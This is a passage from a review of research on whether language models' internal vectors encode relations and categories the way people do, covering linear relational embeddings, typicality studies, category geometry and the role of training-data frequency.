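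The mechanism also seems to be limited to one-to-one relations. In GPT-2 Medium, Merullo and colleagues saw no switch like the one from *Poland* to *Warsaw* when the question asked for a person's nationality, a country's language, or what kind of animal something is. The model got 73% of the nationalities right, so it must have found those answers differently. Only the animal questions in the study concern a thing and its category, and a fixed offset works no better for that relation here than it did in static embeddings.

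### Coordinates that predict the answer

Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, looked for looser arithmetic in six models, including Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 32B and Gemma 3 27B. Each prompt had five examples of a relation, such as countries and their capitals, followed by a question. The researchers used principal component analysis to find the thirty directions in which each model's hidden states varied most. Along each direction, they tried to predict the answer's position, a, from the positions of the question word, q, and the separator between them, s:

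a = αq + βs + γ

A fixed offset is the special case in which α is 1 and β is 0. Other values of α allow relations that no fixed offset can represent. For example, if *old* is at 3 and *young* is at −3, multiplying either position by −1 gives the other.

Lee and Vijayan measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in *a* that the formula explains. They averaged the three highest values across all layers and directions. The averages ranged from 0.65, for English and French words in Gemma 3 27B, to 0.99. Shuffling the answers reduced the averages to 0.02 or less.

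Some of these impressive fits may not reflect the relation between the words. Each prompt contains five examples in a row, so a direction that only encoded a token's position in the prompt would also be easy to predict from the tokens just before it. Shuffling the answers would destroy that pattern too, so the control doesn't rule out this explanation.

The researchers also changed hidden states in four of the models. At the final separator, just before the model's answer, they doubled the hidden state's coordinates along the three best-fitting directions. For comparison, they made a change of the same size along the three worst-fitting directions. The table shows how often the model's answer changed, with the best-fitting directions first.

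| Model | Person and sport | Country and capital | Product and company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 100% / 10% | 100% / 25% | 100% / 16% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 100% / 9% | 96% / 8% | 100% / 18% |
| GPT-J-6B | 98% / 12% | 99% / 1% | 100% / 8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70% / 2% | 72% / 0% | 9% / 6% |

The directions with the best fits clearly affect the answer in the three older models. In Gemma 3 27B, from 2025, they matter less for sports and capitals and hardly at all for products, even though its fits for products were good (0.89). So a good fit doesn't guarantee that the model relies on a direction. The experiment also counted any change of answer as a success, even if the change came from merely disrupting the model, whereas Merullo and colleagues' vector had to turn *China* into *Beijing*.

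### From an offset to a matrix

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested a more general formula, the linear relational embedding:

o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the hidden state of the subject, such as *France*, in a middle layer, and o is the final hidden state, from which the model predicts the first token of the answer. The matrix W and the vector b are the same for every subject of a given relation.

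If W is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula becomes o ≈ s + b, where b is a fixed offset. Estimating b as B − A from one example pair and adding it to C gives C + B − A, the parallelogram rule.

Other matrices can represent relations that a fixed offset can't. Suppose *Chicago* is (2, 5) and *Springfield* is (7, 5), where the second number indicates the state. Adding the same offset to both cities keeps them five units apart, so they can't both end up at *Illinois*. A matrix that sets the first number to zero sends both to (0, 5), which can represent *Illinois*. If the months are evenly spaced around a circle, a matrix that rotates vectors by 30 degrees moves each month to the next, including July to August, where the parallelogram rule failed.

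Hernandez and colleagues did not train W to produce the right answers. Instead, they approximated the model's own calculation, F, in the way that a tangent line approximates a curve near one point. They took a known subject, s₀, and measured how much each number in the output would change if each number in s₀ changed slightly. These rates of change form a matrix, J, and for a nearby subject

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀) = Js + [F(s₀) − Js₀]

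The part in brackets is b. The researchers averaged J and b over eight examples to get a single formula for the relation. Because the formula usually underestimated how much the output changes, they multiplied W by a constant (2.25 for GPT-J, their main model).

The researchers judged the formulas in two ways. The first, faithfulness, is the share of new subjects for which the formula and the full model choose the same next token. It measures agreement with the model rather than with the facts, although they tested only subjects that the model got right.

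Causality measures whether the formula can be used to control the model. Suppose GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the" with *trumpet*, and the aim is to make it say *guitar*, its answer for Cat Stevens. If the formula holds for both musicians, subtracting one equation from the other removes b and leaves o′ − o = W(s′ − s). The necessary change to the hidden state for Miles Davis is therefore

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

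The edit succeeds if the model's top prediction becomes *guitar*. In practice, Hernandez and colleagues used an approximate inverse that leaves out the weakest directions in W, which are mostly noise.

They tested 47 relations, and the formula was more than 60% faithful for almost half of them. A fixed offset did worse in all four groups of relations (facts, common sense, language and stereotypes), so the formula needs the matrix. For capitals, faithfulness was between 84% and 87%, depending on the wording of the prompt, and edits succeeded at least 92% of the time. For people's occupations, faithfulness was between 41% and 46%. For companies and their chief executives, no linear method exceeded 6%, although GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies.

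For almost every relation, edits succeeded more often than the formula's predictions were correct. This is good evidence that the directions in W affect the model's answers, even when the formula leaves out part of the calculation. But the researchers chose the layer and the strength of the approximation separately for each relation to maximize the edits' success.

Another of their experiments shows that a model's hidden state can contain a fact in linear form even when the model copies a false answer from the prompt. They misled GPT-J with prompts that, for example, stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then began the sentence again. Across 11,891 such prompts, the model's top prediction was the true answer only 2% of the time. When the researchers applied each relation's linear formula to the subject's hidden state, the top result was correct 54% of the time.

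### The same measure on a newer model

In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) repeated the faithfulness test on OLMo 3 7B, an open model released in 2025. The differences between relations were as large as before.

| Relation | GPT-J | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Person and professional sport | 78–81% | 95% |
| Country and largest city | – | 92% |
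| Country and capital | 84–87% | 88% |
| Person and occupation | 41–46% | 71% |
| Star and constellation | – | 47% |
| Country and currency | – | 40% |
| Person and father | – | 7% |
| Company and chief executive | 6% or less | 5% |

The figures for OLMo are probably somewhat too high, because Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and the scaling constant using the same subjects they scored. The results for capitals and largest cities also come from fewer than ten test items each. So the higher numbers for sports and occupations don't show that newer models are more linear.

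Some high scores have simple causes. The data include hundreds of landmarks for every continent, so a formula that only has to choose a continent can score well (92%) without representing much about the landmark. Both studies also scored only the first token of the answer. When Rohweder and colleagues asked which university a person had attended, OLMo's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. OLMo also treats the space before a number as a separate token, so the formulas for presidents' birth years and election years at first scored 100% for faithfulness by matching the model only on that space. After the researchers noticed and corrected this, the scores were 74% and 79%.

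The paper *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* uses a different probe that avoids the tangent approximation. It reports that linearity varies between models and layers and can change when a relation is rephrased.

### Is there a separate matrix for each relation?

Rohweder and colleagues found that they could predict how well a formula would work without knowing the relation. They listed the words that each subject's hidden state tended to promote after a neutral prompt, such as "Spain is known for", and checked how high the model's answer to the actual question ranked. Across 28 relations, how high the answer ranked correlated with faithfulness at 0.74 in OLMo 3 7B. The correlation was also positive in the six other models they tested, ranging from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.69 in Gemma 2 9B, and was 0.55 in the newer Qwen3.8 27B.

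On this account, the formula for capitals works because *France* is already closely associated with *Paris*, and the formula for fathers fails because few people are known for who their father is. Relations also tend to be more linear when their subjects and objects often occur together in the training text.

The researchers then tested whether the matrix or the vector b represents the relation, using 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. They combined b from the formula for capitals with the matrix from the formula for largest cities. For Australia, the combined formula should give Sydney if the matrix represents the relation and Canberra if b does. It gave the correct capital for 12 of the 22 countries, the same number as the original formula. Combining b for largest cities with the matrix for capitals reduced the number of correct largest cities from 12 to 8. With b alone,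 the formulas gave no correct capitals or largest cities.

In these formulas, b mostly determines which relation the answer belongs to, while the matrix brings out what the model associates with the country. This partly resembles the older arithmetic, which also represents the relation with a fixed vector. But the matrices are not fully interchangeable, since substituting one from a question about currencies preserved only about half of the correct answers.

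The same pattern may hold more widely. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* applied each relation's matrix to the subjects of every other relation, and concluded that the matrices pick out broad properties that recur across relations instead of encoding each relation separately. If so, a matrix that works well for capitals is weak evidence that the model has a distinct concept of a capital.

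The formula's mistakes support the same conclusion. OLMo itself gave the right capital for all 22 countries, but the formula's wrong answers included Paris for Morocco and Geneva for Switzerland, cities that a person might associate with those countries.

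## Do a model's categories look human when they are tested directly?

A model can match every country with its capital even if its category of countries has different boundaries from the human one. For example, its vectors might group Scotland, Bavaria and Texas with the countries, and adding the country-to-capital offset to Texas might even give Austin. To find out where a category ends, researchers need to test items near its edge, or group the vectors without using human labels and compare the groups with human categories.

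### Good examples and fuzzy edges

In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked people to rate how good an example of its category each item was. They rated an orange as a typical fruit and a squash as a poorer example. Rosch explained such results with prototype theory, which holds that people organize a category around its best examples rather than around features that all members share equally. Exemplar theory instead suggests that people store particular examples. In 1978, Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg asked people to rate how certain they were that an item belonged to a category, and found that everyday categories have fuzzy edges. For example, a dress is a typical piece of clothing, but a bandaid is a doubtful one.

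In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Shani, Soffer and colleagues digitized three of these data sets and compared them with the vectors of more than forty models. Rosch's 1973 set has 48 items in eight categories, her 1975 set has 552 items in ten, and McCloskey and Glucksberg's has 449 items in eighteen.

The models included word2vec, GloVe and two kinds of language model. Encoder models, such as BERT, learn to represent a whole piece of text. Decoder models, such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, learn to predict the next token. Most of the models were decoders, and the largest had 72 billion parameters. Shani and colleagues needed the models' vectors, so they could not test closed models such as GPT-5.

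### Do the vectors fall into human groups?

For each word, the researchers took the static embedding from the model's input layer and the hidden states from all the later layers, using the prompt "This is a" followed by the word. They then grouped the vectors with k-means, which sorts them into a chosen number of compact clusters. They set that number to the number of human categories but gave k-means no category labels.

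Shani and colleagues mainly measured agreement using adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is how much you can learn about an item's human category from its cluster, corrected for chance. It is 1 if the two groupings are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance. They report an average of about 0.45 for static embeddings and 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, which has only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, equalling or beating models a hundred times larger. Word2vec and GloVe also had scores similar to those of much newer models.

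Shani and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo-7B, through its training. Its AMI rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps, then improved slowly. The layer with the best agreement moved from near the end of the network towards the middle.

The exact scores may be unreliable. In the paper's detailed results for static embeddings, no model has an AMI above 0.29 on any of the three data sets, which doesn't fit an average of 0.45. Some values listed for another measure, normalized mutual information, are negative, although it can't fall below zero. Shani and colleagues report that every model beat chance even with static embeddings, but many of the detailed scores are close to zero. The best-layer scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose each layer based on the scores.

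The test also provides little evidence about category boundaries, because every item came from one of the human lists. It shows whether the vectors separate birds from furniture, but not which other items would fall in the bird category. The human lists can also be odd. Rosch's 1973 data include *bat* as an atypical bird, so a model would lose points for separating bats from birds, even though that separation is biologically correct.

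*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2024) reports much higher agreement. It used a reverse-dictionary task, in which a language model gets a description and finds the word. The researchers took the models' vectors for 1,112 objects in 18 categories, including animals, tools and musical instruments. They left out one object at a time, averaged the vectors of the other objects in each category, and assigned the missing object to the category with the nearest average. This typically placed about 90% of the objects in the correct category.

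This was an easier test, because the researchers used human labels to calculate the averages. It shows that the vectors contain enough information to recover the human categories, while k-means tests whether those categories are the most prominent groups in the vectors. The researchers had also removed objects that belonged to more than one category, which simplifies the scoring but excludes many of the items that would show where one category ends and another begins.

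Together, the two studies are good evidence that models and people agree on the clear members of common categories. They provide much less evidence about doubtful members.

### Is *robin* closer to *bird* than *penguin* is?

To test typicality, Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each item and the name of its category. If the vectors reflect typicality, *robin* should be closer to *bird* than *penguin* is. They compared the model's ranking of items with people's ranking using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The table shows some of their results for static embeddings.

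| Model | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 0.442 | 0.349 | 0.437 |
| GloVe | 0.315 | 0.333 | 0.350 |
| CLIP text encoder (ViT-B/32) | 0.527 | 0.315 | 0.286 |
| BERT-large | 0.378 | 0.275 | 0.250 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.122 | 0.161 | 0.155 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.112 | 0.122 | 0.161 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.035 | 0.105 | 0.084 |

The large decoder models correlated very weakly with people's typicality rankings, and even the best results left most of the human ranking unexplained. The layers that grouped items best usually did worse on typicality than the input layer. BERT-large had correlations of −0.120, 0.148 and 0.026 in its best layer for grouping. The results were also weak when the researchers translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian.

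Part of the gap between word2vec and Llama may come from how the models split words into tokens, though Shani and colleagues found no relation between the number of tokens and their results. Llama breaks an item into 2.19 tokens on average, and the researchers averaged the vectors of those tokens. That average may have little to do with the meaning of the whole word. But Gemma splits items no more than BERT does, 1.65 tokens on average, and its correlations are lower.

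The paper also describes its measurements inconsistently. The main text describes comparing each item with the category's name, but the heading of the detailed results describes comparing it with the centre of the model's cluster. The heading also states that higher human scores mean less typical items. If so, a positive correlation would indicate disagreement. The researchers treat positive correlations as agreement, so they may have reversed the scores first.

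More generally, cosine similarity depends on everything the vectors contain. *Bird* is broader and more common than *robin*, and people use it in many other ways, which can also affect the similarity. A low correlation shows that typicality isn't the main thing determining how close an item is to its category's name. The vectors could still contain information about typicality that cosine similarity doesn't capture.

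### Reading one property at a time

Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, looked for such information by choosing a property first. To measure size, they drew a line through the vectors for *small* and *big*, then found where each object fell along it. For danger, they used *safe* and *dangerous*. In its simplest form, the position of a word with vector v is

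position = v · (big − small) / |big − small|

Suppose *small* is (1, 1) and *big* is (5, 4). The difference is (4, 3), which has a length of 5. If *mouse* is (1, 2), *dog* is (2, 4) and *elephant* is (6, 2), their positions are

- mouse: (4 × 1 + 3 × 2) / 5 = 2
- dog: (4 × 2 + 3 × 4) / 5 = 4
- elephant: (4 × 6 + 3 × 2) / 5 = 6

The animals are in the right order. Cosine similarity would not have recovered the full order, because *mouse* and *dog* point in the same direction from the origin and so have the same cosine with *big*. The order of the animals can change along another line, such as the one from *safe* to *dangerous*.

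Grand and colleagues report that this method recovered human judgments for various kinds of objects and properties. Bolukbasi and colleagues had used the same idea to place occupations along the line from *she* to *he*.

The result supports a match in graded structure, at least for properties a researcher can name. The method uses an offset, as the analogies do, but it measures an object's position along the offset instead of requiring the offset to lead to a particular word. It therefore still works when offsets are too inconsistent for the parallelogram rule.

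The vectors may still not reproduce typicality. Shani and colleagues suggest that people find a robin a typical bird partly because of its size, flight and song. Even if the vectors contain all of these properties, something has to combine them with the right weights. In semantic projection, the researcher also chooses the two ends of the line, so the method can show that human scales are available in an embedding, but not that the model relies on them.

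### Do models compress their categories more than people do?

A category saves effort by treating different things alike. The word *bird* covers thousands of species but leaves out what makes each one different. Shani and colleagues tried to measure this trade-off with a formula from information theory. For a set of items X divided into groups C, it is

L = I(X; C) + β × distortion

The first term is the complexity of the grouping, measured in bits:

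I(X; C) = log₂|X| − (1/|X|) × Σ |c| log₂|c|

Here |X| is the number of items, |c| is the number in group c, and the sum is over all groups. The complexity is 0 if all items are in one group and log₂|X| if every item has its own group. The second term, distortion, is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the average vector of its group. The researchers set β to 1 and treated a lower L as a better balance between simplicity and accuracy.

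Suppose a model's vectors have one number each: *robin* is 0, *sparrow* is 1, *penguin* is 4 and *salmon* is 5. People put the penguin with the other birds, but k-means puts it with the salmon.

| Groups | Complexity | Distortion | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| robin, sparrow, penguin / salmon | 0.81 | 2.17 | 2.98 |
| robin, sparrow / penguin, salmon | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The groups found by k-means have a much lower L, although a person would say that one of them is wrong.

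Shani and colleagues found the same pattern, as the clusters from every model had a lower L than the human categories. They concluded that language models compress meaning aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that help them reason flexibly.

The example suggests a less interesting explanation. K-means is designed to minimise distortion, which is one of the two terms in L. Human categories have no vectors of their own, so calculating their distortion requires an embedding. People didn't choose their categories to be compact in that embedding, so k-means clusters will nearly always score lower on distortion. Scoring a model's clusters with distances taken from human judgments could easily favour the human categories instead.

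L also didn't predict how capable a model was. Across thirteen models, its correlation with scores on MMLU, a broad exam in knowledge and reasoning, was −0.20 and not statistically significant. Shani and colleagues take this as a sign that efficient compression and useful reasoning are different things. It could also mean that L doesn't measure anything very important about a model's concepts.

Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, took a very different view of human categories. They argue that efficient compression explains both human categories and the human-like categories that can emerge in some language models, though other advanced models in their study developed simpler systems. Research in this tradition, which began with work on colour names, uses a separate variable to specify what information a category should preserve. Shani and colleagues had no such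 variable and used the spread of the vectors instead. Whether human categories look efficient therefore depends heavily on what counts as lost information.

### Categories as shapes

Some of the most ambitious claims about human-like categories concern the geometry of the vectors that a model uses to choose its next word. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, looked for vectors that represent whole categories, such as *animal*, *mammal* and *bird*. Adding the *animal* vector to a hidden state should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of a mammal relative to a bird. From this requirement they proved that

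animal · (bird − animal) = 0

The difference between the narrower category's vector and the broad category's vector is at right angles to the broad category's vector. If *animal* is (1, 0, 0), then *bird* could be (1, 1, 0) and *mammal* (1, 0, 1). *Bird* adds (0, 1, 0) to the *animal* vector, and *mammal* adds (0, 0, 1).

This avoids the problem Rumelhart and Abrahamson noticed with a single offset for "is a kind of". Categories such as mammals, birds, reptiles and fish also form the corners of a polytope, a shape that extends triangles and pyramids to more dimensions.

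If its category vectors are perfect, the theory predicts no differences in typicality. Every animal word would have the same product with the *animal* vector, so a cat would be exactly as much an animal as a dog, and a penguin would be exactly as much a bird as a robin. Park and colleagues don't expect real vectors to be perfect, and allow for words to be scattered around the predicted value. That scatter might reflect typicality, but nothing in the theory implies that it should.

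Park and colleagues tested the theory mainly on Gemma 2B and got largely similar results with Llama 3 8B. They took their categories from WordNet, keeping the 593 noun and 364 verb categories that had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary.

The researchers first whitened the vectors, which removes correlations between the dimensions and gives every dimension the same variance. They then used 70% of each category's words to calculate its vector and tested it on the other 30%. On a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0, the held-out words usually scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0.

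The results on held-out words are the best evidence here that a model's categories have the same members as human ones. Seventy percent of the mammal words were enough to find most of the others, which would be impossible if WordNet's groups were unrelated to how the model represents words. Related categories, such as birds and mammals, also had similar vectors, but not after shuffling.

The right angles are less convincing. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues applied the same method to five "nonsense" categories of unrelated objects, which shouldn't have this structure, and found the same right angles and polytopes. The vectors of an untrained model formed similar shapes. The vectors for joy and sadness were at right angles, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions.

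They say this happens because whitening pushes the word vectors towards right angles, and random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway. Gemma 2B's vectors have 2,048 dimensions, and the cosine between two random vectors with that many dimensions is typically within about 0.02 of zero.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* illustrates the problem with made-up categories of letters. In a version with three letters, let a, b and c be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Call all three "bleggs", and call a on its own a "lant". If a category's vector is the average of its members, then *blegg* is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), *lant* is (1, 0, 0), and

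blegg · (lant − blegg) = (⅓ × ⅔) − (⅓ × ⅓) − (⅓ × ⅓) = 0

So the equation holds for categories that someone invented a moment ago.

Park and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, acknowledging that the right angles can appear simply because all the words in a narrow category also belong to the broader one. To break that link, they used a separate random 70% of the words for each category. The right angles remained for the real vectors but not for the shuffled ones, where the cosine moved to around −0.2.

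That difference is real, but it may also follow from the result for held-out words. If the *animal* vector works for mammals that weren't used to calculate it, *mammal* will have about the right product with *animal*, and the equation will roughly hold. If so, the special geometry adds little to the simpler finding that WordNet's categories are recognizable in the vectors. Nava and Wyart found the tree of categories in Gemma 2B's vectors too, and showed how word co-occurrence can produce it.

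Park and colleagues also estimated that adding the vector from *plant* to *animal* would multiply the odds of animal words relative to plant words by about 170 on average. It would hardly change the average odds of a reptile relative to a mammal, although individual pairs of words varied. This doesn't show that the model uses the category *animal* earlier in its computation, even though changing the category changes the output, as in a test of a concept's role. The effect follows directly from the vectors in the model's last step, whatever the text is about.

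The method also works only for concepts the model stores as a single token. It can't be applied to Babe Ruth as an example of a baseball player, because his name takes more than one token. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out this limit and extends the search to multi-token names and to the model's inner layers.

### Comparing judgments instead of vectors

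Another way to compare concepts is to give models and people the same task and infer from their answers how they organize those concepts. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du and colleagues, 2024) used 4.7 million judgments about sets of three objects. Usually in this task, the participant picks the object that is least like the other two. Given a robin, a penguin and a hammer, most people would pick the hammer. Given a robin, a penguin and an airplane, the choice depends on whether the participant gives more weight to flying or to being alive.

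The judgments covered 1,854 objects and came from language models and from multimodal models, which also learn from pictures. There are more than a billion ways to choose three of these objects, so the researchers could collect only a small fraction of the possible judgments. They used the judgments they collected to build a 66-dimensional embedding that captures which objects the models treat as similar.

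Unlike most of the vectors discussed so far, these came from a model's answers rather than from inside it. The researchers could interpret the 66 dimensions, and found that the embeddings aligned strongly with activity in several human brain areas that respond to objects and scenes. They describe the models' representations as fundamentally similar to human ones, though not identical.

Similarity judgments give better evidence of a match in graded structure than a category test does, because they don't force an object to be either in or out of a group. They can also reveal distinctions that no one listed in advance. But a person still has to name the dimensions afterwards, and a name like "animal-related" can fit the best examples without fitting the rest. Brain activity is also an indirect check, because two systems can separate faces from buildings in the same way and still disagree about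 what counts as a building.

Pictures may not be essential for this kind of agreement. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) studied models trained only to predict text. Their vectors also predicted human judgments and aligned closely with brain activity. The paper concludes that language alone is enough to learn critical aspects of human concepts.

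### What text leaves out

The cognitive scientists Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy argued in 2021 that people also use word meanings to perceive, act and pursue goals. Someone who knows what a chair is can recognize one, decide to sit on it, and understand a request to bring another. A model could put *chair* close to *sofa* and *stool*, as people do, without being able to do any of this.

Later comparisons support the part of this argument about perception and action. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with human ratings of about 4,400 words. Some ratings concerned emotion or how easily people can picture what a word refers to. Others concerned the senses or the parts of the body people use to interact with it. Models without sensory experience matched the human ratings much better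 on features that don't depend on the senses or movement.

The preprint of that study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, which was also trained on images. GPT-4 did better on the sensory and motor ratings, and the researchers linked this to the images. The benefit seemed to extend to touch, perhaps because a picture can show that something is rough or soft. But the two models differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the images.

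Shani and colleagues' results are another hint that training on pictures helps. The highest correlation with typicality in their study came from the text encoders of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, but this was on the smallest of the three data sets. Word2vec, which was trained without pictures, did better than CLIP on the other two.

These findings fit the evidence that text alone can predict human similarity judgments. People can often tell from reading that a violin is more like a cello than a drum, without knowing how any of them feels to play. A model can therefore match people closely on which objects are alike, but less closely on what those objects are like to see, touch or use.

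Better sensory ratings would answer only part of Lake and Murphy's objection. A rating of how much people use their hands with a hammer is still a description, and a model can give the right number without the concept guiding anything it does. To test whether a concept has the same role in a model as in people, researchers would need to change whether the model treats something as a hammer, then check whether its plans for driving in a nail also change.

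## What does it mean when analogies fail on rare words and facts?

Language models and people agree fairly well about common things such as birds, tools and musical instruments. Analogy tests also mostly use common words, partly because researchers usually remove questions that contain rare ones. Scores on rare words are often low, and a low score has several possible explanations.

### How rare words disappear from benchmarks

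An embedding normally has vectors only for the words in a fixed vocabulary, so researchers have to decide how to handle questions that contain other words. In *Learning Word Vectors for 157 Languages*, Grave, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) trained vectors on Wikipedia and web pages and tested them on analogies in ten languages. For the tests, they kept only the 200,000 most frequent words in each language. The table shows six of the languages. Coverage is the share of questions whose words were all kept. The last column is coverage multiplied by accuracy, which is the share of all questions answered correctly.

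| Language | Coverage | Accuracy | Correct, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 100% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| French | 92.5% | 73.6% | 68.1% |
| Finnish | 92.2% | 70.3% | 64.8% |
| German | 81.1% | 72.9% | 59.1% |
| Polish | 63.4% | 67.9% | 43.0% |
| Hindi | 70.7% | 32.1% | 22.7% |

Adding web pages to Polish Wikipedia raised accuracy from 58.2% to 67.9%, but coverage fell from 69.5% to 63.4%. Accuracy could not be higher than coverage if questions with missing words counted as mistakes, so the accuracy figures must leave those questions out. This can distort comparisons between embeddings. As a share of all the questions, correct answers rose by less than three points.

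Some of the missing words may be unusual forms of common words rather than names for rare concepts, because Polish words have many endings and each form counts as a separate word. On the other hand, coverage doesn't include pairs the researchers had already dropped because one of the words became a phrase in translation.

Leaving out rare words can also change a finding. In *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly twentieth-century American texts associated Asian surnames, compared with white ones, with words for outsiders, such as *devious* and *bizarre*. The association was stronger for the most frequent Asian surnames than for the full list. The researchers think this is because the most frequent surnames tend to belong to historical figures, such as Mao.

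Newman-Griffis, Lai and Fosler-Lussier (2017), in *Insights into Analogy Completion from the Biomedical Domain*, built 61,250 analogy questions from 25 relations in a database of medical terms, such as the relation between a drug and its trade name. Even for this specialised test, they used only terms that appeared at least 25 times in a large collection of biomedical abstracts, so that the vectors had a reasonable chance of being useful.

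In one study, researchers tested five sets of static embeddings, all trained on biomedical abstracts. Average accuracy on the analogy questions was between 10% and 12%. It was much higher for some relations, including the one between a substance and its salt form, where it exceeded 50%. For others, such as the relation between a body part and the structure it belongs to, it stayed below 5%. Most of the terms were phrases, which the researchers represented by averaging the vectors of their words. This crude method doesn't explain all the failures, because the few questions made up entirely of single words weren't consistently easier.

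These results show that a low score is hard to interpret, since the vectors might lack the medical concepts or might contain them in a form that the arithmetic can't use. The results are not evidence of how much medicine a current language model knows.

### Counting facts in the training text

Frequency also matters for the linear formulas that Hernandez and colleagues found in large language models. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) compared how well these formulas worked with how often the facts appeared in the training text.

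The researchers started with 25 factual relations, including countries and their currencies, companies and their headquarters, people and their mothers, and stars and their constellations. They dropped the relation between landmarks and continents because 74% of the answers were Antarctica. For each remaining relation, they estimated a formula from eight examples.

The models were GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo, whose training text is public. For the OLMo models, the researchers reconstructed the text sequences used in training and searched about two trillion tokens for some 10,000 names. They counted a co-occurrence whenever a subject and its object, such as *France* and *Paris*, appeared in the same sequence. They couldn't reconstruct GPT-J's sequences, so they counted documents that contained both names. On OLMo's data, the two methods gave very similar counts.

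Causality measures how often an edit based on the formula changes the model's answer to the intended one. The main result was that, across relations, causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of co-occurrences between subjects and objects. It correlated less strongly with the individual frequencies of subjects (0.66) and objects (0.59).

Merullo and colleagues called a relation nearly linear if its causality was above 0.9. Relations consistently reached this level once their pairs co-occurred, on average, about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B, though some relations needed fewer. The researchers also tested versions of the OLMo models saved at points in training from 41 billion to two trillion tokens. Relations with enough co-occurrences were already nearly linear in the early versions, so the number of examples seems to have mattered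 more than the length of training.

These thresholds are averages over whole relations. If nine pairs co-occur 10 times each and a tenth co-occurs 9,910 times, the average is 1,000, although nine of the ten pairs are rare. So we can't use the thresholds to determine whether a model represents a particular rare pair linearly. They also come from only three models, the largest of which has about seven billion parameters.

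The correlation also doesn't show that co-occurrences cause the linear structure. To test that, the researchers would have had to retrain a model on altered text, which was too expensive. Korchinski and colleagues ran the experiment on static embeddings, where it is cheap. They deleted the co-occurrences of the tested pairs, and the analogies mostly still worked. A high count may partly mean that the text has a lot of other information about the same things. A text that mentions France and Paris together thousands of times will also link each of them to *French*, *Seine* and *Louvre*, but it may link Arcturus and its constellation, Boötes, to very little that would distinguish them from other stars and constellations.

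The correlation was weaker, at 0.42, for eight relations that concern common sense rather than facts. Counting pairs is also less suitable for these relations, because a model can learn what a historian is from many sentences that never contain the phrase "researching history", which was the subject in one of the pairs.

### Correct answers that the linear test misses

The relation between stars and constellations shows that a model can fail a linear test on facts it knows. After seeing five examples of stars with their constellations, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of the other stars. The examples could show the model what kind of answer to give, but not which constellation contains a different star. Yet the relation's causality score on the linear test was only 44%. A star and its constellation appeared together about 21 times on average in the full training data, roughly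 a fiftieth of the level at which relations in OLMo-7B became reliably linear.

Someone who ran only the linear test might have concluded that OLMo-7B had learned little about constellations. A gap this large was unusual, since accuracy and causality in the final model differed by 11 points on average. Of the relations tested, only products and their companies had a similar problem, and they were also rare in the training text.

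The reverse can also happen during training, when a linear formula can evidently start to work before the model answers reliably. At one point, causality for foods and their countries was 65%, but the model answered only 42% of the questions correctly.

Merullo and colleagues also tried to predict from these measurements how often a name appeared in the training text. They fitted their method on OLMo-7B and applied it to GPT-J. About 65% of the method's predictions for objects were within a factor of ten of the real count, compared with 42% for a method that used only the model's accuracy and confidence. Linear structure can be a useful guide to frequency in general but very misleading about a single name. The method predicted 974,550 appearances for *Boötes*, which actually appeared 2,817 times. For Princess Diana, whose name appeared 27,094 times, it predicted 5,826 appearances when the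 subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

### Four explanations for a failed analogy

An analogy that should lead from Arcturus to Boötes could fail for at least four reasons, and each needs a different check.

| Possible explanation | Check | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no concept of Boötes | Ask about Boötes in many ways, including by giving the start of a passage the model probably saw in training | The model fails every time |
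| The vector for *Boötes* is unreliable because the word is rare | Repeat the calculation with other vectors that fit the same text about equally well | The answer keeps changing |
| The model stores the relation in a form the test can't read | Ask the model directly, then train a more flexible probe on some stars and test it on others | The model answers correctly, and the probe may find what the analogy missed |
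| The model's concept of a constellation differs from ours | Compare the wrong answers to many related questions | One alternative category explains most of them |

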